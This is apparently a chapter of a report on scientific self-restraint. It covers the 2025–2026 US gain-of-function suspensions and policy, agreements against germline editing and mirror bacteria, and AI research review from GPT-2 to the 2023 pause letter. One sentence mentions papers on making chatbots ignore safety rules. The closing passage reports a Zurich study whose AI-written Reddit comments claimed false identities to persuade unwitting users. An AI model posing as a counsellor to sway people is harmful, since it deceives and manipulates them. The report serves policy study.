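NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. A *Science* news story a year later reported 40 suspended projects, about half of which involved tuberculosis, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some of the others studied antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen.

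Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few scientists expect a laboratory strain to cause an explosive epidemic. NIH had flagged 12 of the suspended awards under the part of the order on resistance to treatment. American reviewers have refused experiments in this category more consistently than any other kind since 1976, so it is reasonable to examine them. Treatment Action Group argued that the projects studied existing resistance and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

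NIH's own specialists agreed that some of the work was safe. NIAID staff listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. NIH confirmed this in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, and wrote that staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects were really dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, reported that Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. Memoli also flagged 172 other awards for possible suspension.

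NIH defended the pause as temporary and said a final decision would follow under the new policy. Pausing projects before assessing them can make sense when a hazard is urgent and the pause is short, but this pause turned out to be long. In its June notice, NIH had also suspended projects "meeting the definition" of DGOF, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply a definition without making an assessment.

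Forty organisations objected in a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology. ASM (2025) wrote that NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and that the projects had already passed scientific and biosafety review.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

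1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules
2. weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
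7. re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must both involve an outcome on the list and be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or large losses to agriculture. The harm can come from information as well as from an escaped microbe.

The seven outcomes closely resemble those that university boards already looked for, but the boards had to review only work on 15 agents. The new policy has no list of agents, so it would probably have required review of the Australian mousepox study of 2001. It would also bar federal money for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which a team led by an NIH scientist did as recently as 2012, according to 虎嗅网.

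Most disputes are likely to concern a second category, "potential DGOF", which is research that relevant experts would expect to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of leading to one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund it only after an independent review body has considered whether it would be DGOF. The policy therefore replaces "reasonably anticipated" with two thresholds, a substantial risk for the ban and a non-trivial one for review, but does not quantify either.

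If a microbiologist's study of how a bacterium survives an antibiotic might produce a more resistant strain, she and her university committee must now write a plan that changes the experiment to prevent that outcome. Under P3CO review, she could have argued that the benefits justified making the strain. A footnote allows reviewers to weigh a contribution to drugs or vaccines against the possible harm, but it does not specify how large the contribution must be.

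The review body addresses several of GAO's complaints about its predecessor, the P3CO group. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the threats that led officials to keep the earlier group secret may make recruitment difficult. It can also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not DGOF, so it can find proposals that nobody referred, which the P3CO group had no way to do. Like that group, it can only advise the funding agency.

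Researchers who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected DGOF result. Institutions must also accept that compliance is "material" (a term from false-claims law) to the government's decision to pay them. A university that wrongly certifies a project could therefore face a fraud case as well as lose a grant.

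### Private and computational work

The ban applies to federal money. A university that receives federal money must report its privately funded DGOF to its main federal funder every year, but it does not have to stop the work. A company with no federal funding does not have to report anything, though the U.S. government warns that ignoring the rules could count against the company if it later applies for a grant or contract.

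The amount of research this leaves out is unclear. When GAO asked in 2022 and 2023, White House officials could not say how much work on enhanced pathogens had private funding. They had designed P3CO review for federal grants because they understood that the government funded most such work. The new reports from universities should help test that assumption, but they will not cover laboratories that take no federal money.

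Research done entirely on a computer is also exempt, even if it designs a new biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, which follows the 2014 precedent. Applying it only then makes sense for preventing accidents, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it does much less to prevent misuse, because somebody else could make the agent from the design. The White House is to convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI, but the policy gives that group no power to halt a project.

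### Five months later

The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the review body, so the deadline was 18 October counting from the document's date, or 26 October counting from its release. Guidance for universities was due within 120 days, in the second half of November, but another passage in the policy allows departments 180 days for their guidance, which would extend the deadline to January 2027.

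NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. By then, ASPR had announced that a federally funded research centre would run the review body to keep it independent. ASPR had not listed any reviews but had promised further details.

The delay affects the suspended projects, which NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Most had therefore waited well over a year without anyone deciding whether they were dangerous. NIH has also suspended at least several more since the original group. Under this report's definitions these projects are delayed, but a delay this long can end a project, because a laboratory without a grant may have to let its staff go.

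### For and against the ban

Supporters of the new policy argue that the old system let agencies judge research that they wanted to fund. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer be able to mark their own homework. This criticism fairly describes the old system, under which NIAID decided which of its own projects to refer for P3CO review. The new policy does not fully remove the problem, because an agency can still disregard the review body's recommendation.

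The more basic argument for a ban is that the risk outweighs the benefit. Lipsitch said in 2017 that the experiments had done "almost nothing to improve our preparedness" for a pandemic, and that a proper review should disallow them. He also wanted the limits to cover privately funded work. Samuel Stanley, then chair of the NSABB, replied that dangerous strains would evolve in nature whether or not scientists made them first, and that research could help people recognise them.

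The evidence on the research's benefits is mixed. Seven of the eight experts whom GAO interviewed thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. The disagreement is partly about what counts as helping. Some people credit an experiment if its results informed a vaccine years later, while others credit it only if the vaccine's developers used it directly. The research has achieved little by the second standard, but the same is true of a lot of basic biology that nobody proposes to ban.

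Most critics of the 2026 policy accept that some experiments should not happen, but object to how widely the policy applies. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's categories were so broad that it could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training in the US.

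Even Lipsitch thought the policy so uncertain in practice that it could prove either too lenient or too strict, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to deter all research on infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it.

Gronvall's claim about motive is hard to establish, but her point about prediction is strong. A scientist who could lose five years of funding for failing to recognise a forbidden result has good reason to avoid the whole subject. The government could then see few violations and not realise that the rule is too broad.

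### Scientific review or political decision?

The 21 projects in 2014 and the 40 in 2025 stopped receiving funding because a presidential administration decided that a category of research was too risky. Neither decision was collective scientific review in the sense used here, because nobody had judged the individual projects. In both cases, some scientists had campaigned for limits and others against them, and the government chose between the two sides.

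In 2014 NIH discussed each project with its researchers and exempted 10, while the NSABB worked on a permanent policy. This was largely scientific review within a political decision. In 2025 NIAID's staff began a similar assessment, but the deputy director overruled them. A political order then suspended work that scientific review would have let continue, at least on the projects the staff had judged safe. Those projects' suspensions should not count as evidence that scientists stop dangerous research.

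This does not make the ban illegitimate. The public bears the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic, so an elected government has a strong claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Virologists have no special authority to decide that, and many depend on the grants at stake. But they do know more about whether a particular tuberculosis experiment could start an epidemic, and the government was wrong to suspend research in 2025 before settling that question.

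The new review body could separate the two questions, with the government setting the limit and specialists deciding which projects exceed it. Its first real test will be the suspended tuberculosis studies. If it clears most of them, the NIAID staff whom Memoli overruled will have been right, and the researchers will have lost well over a year waiting for a second review to reach the same conclusion.

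## Agreements not to begin: germline editing and mirror life

The American funding suspensions halted experiments already under way, disrupting the work of people who had grants and staff. Preventing research that nobody has started ought to be easier. Scientists have tried to do this twice, by agreeing not to create children from genetically edited embryos and not to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules. The agreement on edited children lasted less than three years, while the one on mirror bacteria has held so far, though nobody is able to make them yet.

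### The 2015 statement on edited embryos

Gene editing makes precise changes to the DNA of living cells. In somatic editing, such as editing a patient's blood cells to treat sickle-cell anaemia, the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germline editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so every cell of the resulting child carries the change and the child can pass it on.

In April 2015 researchers in China reported that they had tried to edit out a gene for a potentially fatal blood disorder in human embryos. The embryos could not have developed into babies, but some scientists still called for restraint. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the 12-member organising committee, which included Paul Berg. Both had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

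In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee called any clinical use of germline editing "irresponsible" unless and until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee it. The committee worried that an edit might change the wrong piece of DNA or reach only some of an embryo's cells. A harmful change would be hard to remove once it had spread through the population. Enhancements available only to some people could also make society more unequal.

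The committee wanted preparatory laboratory work on embryos to continue under legal and ethical oversight, provided nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It also expected to reconsider regularly whether to allow such pregnancies as knowledge and public opinion changed.

*Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, from the campaign group the Center for Genetics and Society, called the statement's conclusion "inconclusive". That seems harsh, because the statement found that no proposed use met its conditions. Its weakness was that it did not specify who would decide when a consensus existed, or whom a scientist should tell about a colleague's plan. It accepted that each country had authority over its own laboratories, and asked the academies to create an international forum.

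### He Jiankui's announcement

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited. Some people had known beforehand, but none of them stopped him. He later received a criminal sentence for this work.

A second international summit took place the same month. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) cited the first committee's judgement that clinical use would be irresponsible. In 2019 some scientists called for a moratorium, but others objected. By 2026 companies were pursuing embryo editing.

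The 2015 statement may have restrained some people despite the one breach. A clinic that considered starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and decided against it would probably have left no public record. But this was the only thing the statement opposed, and somebody did it within three years.

Evans, Devaraj and colleagues (2025), two synthetic biologists and three scholars of ethics and philosophy, write that the boundary between somatic and germline editing has held for 50 years. He Jiankui's announcement is an obvious counterexample. Their praise for the boundary's clarity is better supported, because a researcher could hardly cross it by accident. Most European countries have written it into law, and it left researchers free to develop somatic treatments for sickle-cell disease.

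### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life on Earth almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed components in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

By itself, a mirror bacterium would work like an ordinary one. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. It would exist only if people built it, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

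Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems might fail to detect them. Immune systems detect microbes largely through molecules that fit together, as a glove fits one hand and not the other. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin or gut lining, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way could multiply undetected and kill their host. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them either.

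In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out a mirror organism spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some places, but that nobody could deploy them widely enough to stop the spread.

A single mirror protein poses no such threat, because it cannot reproduce. Mirror molecules are attractive as medicines because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so a dose can last much longer.

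### How the would-be builders changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University warned of the danger of mirror life in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. Biologists gave the warning little thought because a whole mirror-image organism seemed so remote. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes what happened when it began to seem less remote.

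In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They agreed that mirror bacteria were a strong candidate. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, told Ornes that everybody there "thought this was cool". The foundation gave four researchers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, $4 million to study mirror cells. Government funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

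Glass later noticed that the Virginia meeting had included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. The 1975 Asilomar conference had much the same gap. The chemists and biologists in Virginia also knew too little about each other's progress to see how their work might combine.

The alarm came from outside this group. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried, and in February 2022 he took his argument to David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper ten years earlier. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but neither Relman nor the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted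 could find one.

In late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group that now included Adamala asked experts to try to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unconcerned at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He then looked at the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader and take hold of it. Those steps depend on handedness, so the body might never begin to respond.

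Adamala and her colleagues did not renew their grant. Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun work on a mirror cell in about 2018 and had looked forward to the field's success. They came to believe that curiosity was not a good enough reason to make something so dangerous. Adamala's project had made little progress, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic slowed its start, so she gave up less by abandoning it than she would have a few years later. She still works on ordinary synthetic cells.

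This project's own researchers *stopped* it after discussion with their peers. It is harder to say how many others ended the same way, because nobody seems to have published a list of the projects that ended, or of the reasons. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reported no known active projects, though the EU, the US and China had all funded some in the past.

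### What the 2024 warning asked for

The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report on feasibility and risks. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build a mirror organism.

Adamala and colleagues wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. They applied this standard even to organisms designed to die outside the laboratory, because the safeguards could fail and others could remove them fairly easily. They recommended that nobody be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that funders say publicly that they won't pay for it.

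The signers thought the world would lose little by holding back. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates among them, studies the origin of life at the University of Chicago. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), researchers had once proposed using mirror cells to make mirror molecules, but advances in chemistry had made the cells unnecessary. Szostak thought the other motive for creating them was the challenge. Michael Kay, another signer, develops mirror-image drugs at the University of Utah and sees a larger benefit. He told the university in an interview that mirror bacteria could make such drugs on a large scale much more efficiently than chemists do now, but he still wanted mirror life to remain hypothetical.

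### Statements and funding bans, 2025–2026

In February 2025, after discussions at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless future research convincingly showed that the risks would not be severe. Nearly 100 experts, including scientists and ethicists, met in Paris that June and agreed that the risks were significant, according to the Institut Pasteur. Meetings followed in September in Manchester and at the US National Academies. The Manchester meeting produced no concrete agreement on which research to restrict.

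UN bodies, private funders and the U.S. government also began to act. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, issued in March 2026, called the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating organisms "extraordinarily high", and proposed a global forum to define red lines. In July the U.S. government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

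These measures leave privately funded laboratories largely unrestricted, and the two *Science* authors writing in Think Global Health concluded that scientific self-restraint "is not enough". A formal prohibition may be harder to agree on than the signatures suggest. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a meeting of 125 participants, including biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff, who disagreed about self-replicating systems of mirror molecules. Some people see these systems as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine, while others think nobody should create them. Many participants worked in university biosafety programmes or federal oversight, so they might have to enforce any ban.

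### Is the risk overstated?

Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also had doubts about sounding the alarm so early (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, and Kay agrees that one might struggle to find enough food. The counterargument is that some nutrients have no handedness and that bacteria evolve.

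Another objection is that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune reaction than experiments on isolated mirror proteins suggest. It would contain complex sugars called glycans, which vary more in their handedness than proteins or DNA do, and immune systems can recognise both forms. More generally, Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that much of the discussion is speculative because nobody knows whether such organisms would be stable or competitive outside very controlled conditions.

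These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is certain, but the *Science* authors argued only that they could not rule it out. To answer them, a critic would need to show that mirror bacteria would reliably starve or that immune systems would reliably catch them, and nobody has done so. Researchers can test part of this without building an organism, by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and both sides favour such experiments. This makes progress easier than in the dispute over recombinant DNA, where the pause itself delayed much of the evidence.

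### Is a ban premature?

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image proteins and DNA, opposes early restrictions mainly because he thinks a mirror cell is a long way off. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone had reported. A cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which biologists have not characterised, and they would all have to work together. He compares restricting basic research now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

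The comparison is flawed because an electrical accident cannot reproduce and spread. Esvelt answers that no economic benefit justifies risking humanity's whole future. That argument is strong against building a mirror organism, but much weaker against making a mirror protein for a cancer drug, where the benefit is nearer and many more steps would have to follow before a catastrophe.

Zhu writes that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, and he and more than a dozen other researchers have begun drafting voluntary limits. Tighter restrictions could hurt his own work, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he also knows better than most people how slow the chemistry is.

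### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the dispute would permit small mirror molecules and forbid a living mirror bacterium. They disagree about the steps in between, especially building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in every cell. A mirror version could make mirror drugs efficiently, but a mirror cell would also need one.

| Proposal | Where it would draw the line | Mirror ribosome |
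|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues, 2024 | Before a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins | Not singled out |
| Evans and colleagues, 2025 | Several possible stopping points, each with a fresh review | Could be the forbidden step for now |
| Zhu, 2025 | A checkpoint once somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell | Allowed for its medical uses |

Evans and colleagues complain that the *Science* paper said little about which preliminary research was acceptable. The paper named two things that nobody should make and explicitly protected research on mirror drugs, but it left a wide range of research in between unaddressed. Adamala has since said that the ribosome is a natural place to stop, because the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward.

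Evans and colleagues argue that a good barrier is one researchers can recognise and that carries some moral weight. They criticise a rule that would allow embryo editing only for "serious" disease, because people disagree about whether deafness counts. A mirror ribosome is easy to recognise as a barrier, because its makers would know they had made one. Later barriers, such as allowing only mirror cells that cannot reproduce, are also clear, but Evans and colleagues think they lie too close to the danger. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that at a Geneva panel that year, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation, likewise preferred a few narrow red lines to a framework meant to anticipate every danger.

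Zhu's checkpoint would preserve more research, but it relies on a long delay between the first ordinary synthetic cell and the first mirror cell, during which governments could write rules. If the delay is short, the rules could easily come too late. American officials took 38 months to replace the 2014 funding pause with a permanent policy, and that involved only one country.

### Why one agreement failed and the other has held

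Feasibility probably accounts for most of the difference. By December 2015 gene editing was in broad use in biomedical research, and scientists had already tried it on human embryos. A researcher who wanted to ignore the summit had most of the tools, and it took only one to break the germline agreement. No single researcher could make a mirror organism today. Kay estimates that making one would take one to three decades even if scientists made it a priority, and would need a huge international consortium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, still gives a range of ten to 30 years.

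The rewards differ too. Germline editing offers some parents the hope of a child without a severe inherited disease, and whoever did it first could expect to be famous. No patients are waiting for mirror bacteria, and chemists can already make many of the molecules the bacteria might produce. Kay wanted to set limits "before anyone's livelihood depends on this". Setting them is already becoming harder for the mirror ribosome, which some drug researchers want.

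It also matters who would be harmed. The medical risks of germline editing fall on the child and later generations, and people disagree about whether its wider social effects are bad. A scientist could think that a particular edit was safe and kind. An escaped mirror bacterium, however, could kill the person who made it, so even a selfish researcher who believes the prediction has good reason to stop. Not every expert believes it, as Ellington's doubts show.

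The mirror-life warning gained credibility because some of the scientists who wrote it were giving up their own plans to build mirror life. He Jiankui, by contrast, was not on the committee that wrote the 2015 statement. But the scientists who had planned to build mirror life joined the warning after others had raised the risks, and Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised them herself. Zhu, whose group made the record-length mirror protein, did not co-author the paper. The agreement therefore has wide support for its final prohibition but much less for any restriction that would affect a working laboratory now.

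The absence of a mirror organism between December 2024 and December 2026 is weak evidence that the agreement works, because nobody could have built one in that time. The record would look the same if half the signers had intended to break their word. The germline agreement also appeared to be holding in December 2017, two years after the Washington summit, but the first gene-edited babies were born the following year. The abandoned grant and the funders' refusals are better evidence, because they changed what people did.

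## Hazard review of AI research, 2019–2026

Review of AI research has usually come after a company has trained a model or an author has written a paper. Reviewers then have to decide who else may have the result, and on what terms. Biologists, by contrast, could agree not to build mirror bacteria long before anyone knew how to.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a given text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the weights of the full version. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

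*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's next step, which it called staged release. The company released four sizes of the model over nine months, from 124 million weights to about 1.5 billion, and studied the risks with outside partners between releases. After the third release, in August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the model or a partner's findings could still change the plan. It released the full model in November.

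OpenAI went ahead partly because of a Cornell University survey in which people rated how credible they found the model's writing. According to OpenAI, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the size below that. OpenAI thought the increase from 6.72 to 6.91 was small enough to favour release. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision but is a poor general rule, because a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can accept many small increases that add up to a large one.

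OpenAI also knew that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse, but it had found minimal evidence that anyone was doing so. No disaster followed the full release, but this does not prove that the delay was unnecessary. OpenAI could count only the misuse that somebody noticed, and fluent machine-written text is hard to spot.

The delay could work only while nobody else made a copy. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, and explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. His copy was weaker than the original, so releasing it would have mattered little, but this was a rare case of peers talking an AI researcher out of a release. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released their own full-size copy,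 more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

A later attempt at staged release failed much faster. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, without giving them the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2's weights by nine months as a precaution, but its research continued unaffected. In 2020 the company announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and sold access to it without releasing the weights.

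### How conferences review papers

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has reviewed papers for ethical problems since 2020. A technical reviewer who sees a problem ticks a box on the review form. Ethics reviewers then read the paper and may ask the authors to discuss a risk, replace a dataset or restrict access to their code. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as "educational, not prohibitive".

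At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers only advise, and the programme committee makes every decision (NeurIPS, 2026). The committee may in rare cases reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. When it has rejected papers on these grounds, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

Conferences on language technology use a similar system. At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, the North American branch of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 38 reviewers from 22 countries took part, and none reviewed a paper from their own country. Of the 30 flagged papers that still had a chance of acceptance, the two ethics chairs then recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four. Authors who did not meet their conditions by the final deadline would lose their place at the conference.

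ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists figures for many of these conferences. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the NeurIPS chairs on the first year of review there.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
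| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 15 | 4 recommended |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | Unclear | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 or 500 | Not given | Not given |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | Not given | Not given |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 55 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | Not given | 4 recommended |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 47 | Not given |
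| ACL 2025 | 262 | 36 | 10, possibly recommendations |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

In 2020 the two conferences rejected 10 of 28 papers (36%). From 2021 on, the meetings that recorded rejections flagged 1,932 papers and rejected, or recommended rejecting, 19 of them (about 1%). The drop may partly reflect a change in which papers were reviewed, rather than more lenient reviewers. NeurIPS sent ethics reviewers only papers likely to be accepted on technical grounds in the first year of its ethics review, but sent them every flagged paper from 2021. The one rejection at NeurIPS in 2021 equals about 0.01% of that year's 9,122 main-track submissions.

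Conferences also refused fewer papers than ethics reviewers recommended rejecting. Under ACL's current system, authors get reviews from a shared pool and then choose a conference. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) shows that only one of the four papers that ethics reviewers wanted to reject went on to the 2024 conference, which rejected it. The other three may have been abandoned, revised or submitted elsewhere. Seven papers with serious problems also went on to the conference, which accepted three of them.

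More recent figures are sparse. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for 21,575 submissions but not the number of papers flagged. ICLR (2026), another large conference's report, describes rejecting papers with invented references and investigating threats against reviewers, but gives no count of papers that raised concerns about hazard.

### What the reviewers were worried about

Few of these papers were hazardous in the way that research making a virus more transmissible is. In 2021, papers at NeurIPS were most often flagged for harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47), which included plagiarism. By 2023, discrimination and bias had become the largest category, with 122 of the 395 papers flagged in the main track, according to NeurIPS (2023). Another category, inappropriate applications, had 76 papers, and some papers were in several categories.

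The concern closest to dual-use research is attacks on AI systems. A paper that explains how to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules helps the company fix the weakness, but it also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. ACL's 2024 ethics chairs recommended that authors tell the company before publishing and give it a chance to fix the problem, which would delay a paper without removing anything from it.

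Whether a paper received ethics review depended a good deal on luck. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers, about 13% of each list, were on both. Either most of the flags were mistaken or the committees missed most of the papers with problems.

Technical reviewers seem to have flagged some papers unnecessarily and missed others they should have flagged. In about 35% of cases where two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, neither found an ethical problem. Some technical reviewers had apparently flagged papers because they disliked them. But when the chairs later searched for keywords, they found papers that nobody had flagged, including some on surveillance. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence that the conferences received nothing worth rejecting.

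Review changed papers more often than it stopped them. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021, and all eight were eventually published. It rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, and that paper's authors could not realistically have made the required changes in time.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that people still asked whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. The ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 papers in the datasets and benchmarks track, and thought the problems in four were severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's chairs were responsible for the final decisions.

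AI researchers often post their papers online before or during review, so the conference may be judging work that people have already read.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside experts. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

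More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major laboratory announced that it would comply. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. When it introduced Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of its tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

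Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter, so his statement isn't evidence that the letter changed OpenAI's plans. He also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter doesn't seem to have affected the training of large models.

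Even a willing laboratory would have struggled to follow the request, because nobody can measure how powerful a model is until they have trained at least part of it. A limit on computation would have been easier to check. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also did not sign the letter, whereas the 1974 moratorium had the support of those leading the work it restricted.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

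University ethics committees mainly protect research subjects. In the University of Zurich case, the subjects did not know they were in an experiment.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the university posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know how well AI could change people's minds. They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 after leaving out deleted posts. A team member checked each comment for harmful content, but some still claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.

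The university's ethics committee had considered the plan beforehand. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were "not legally binding".

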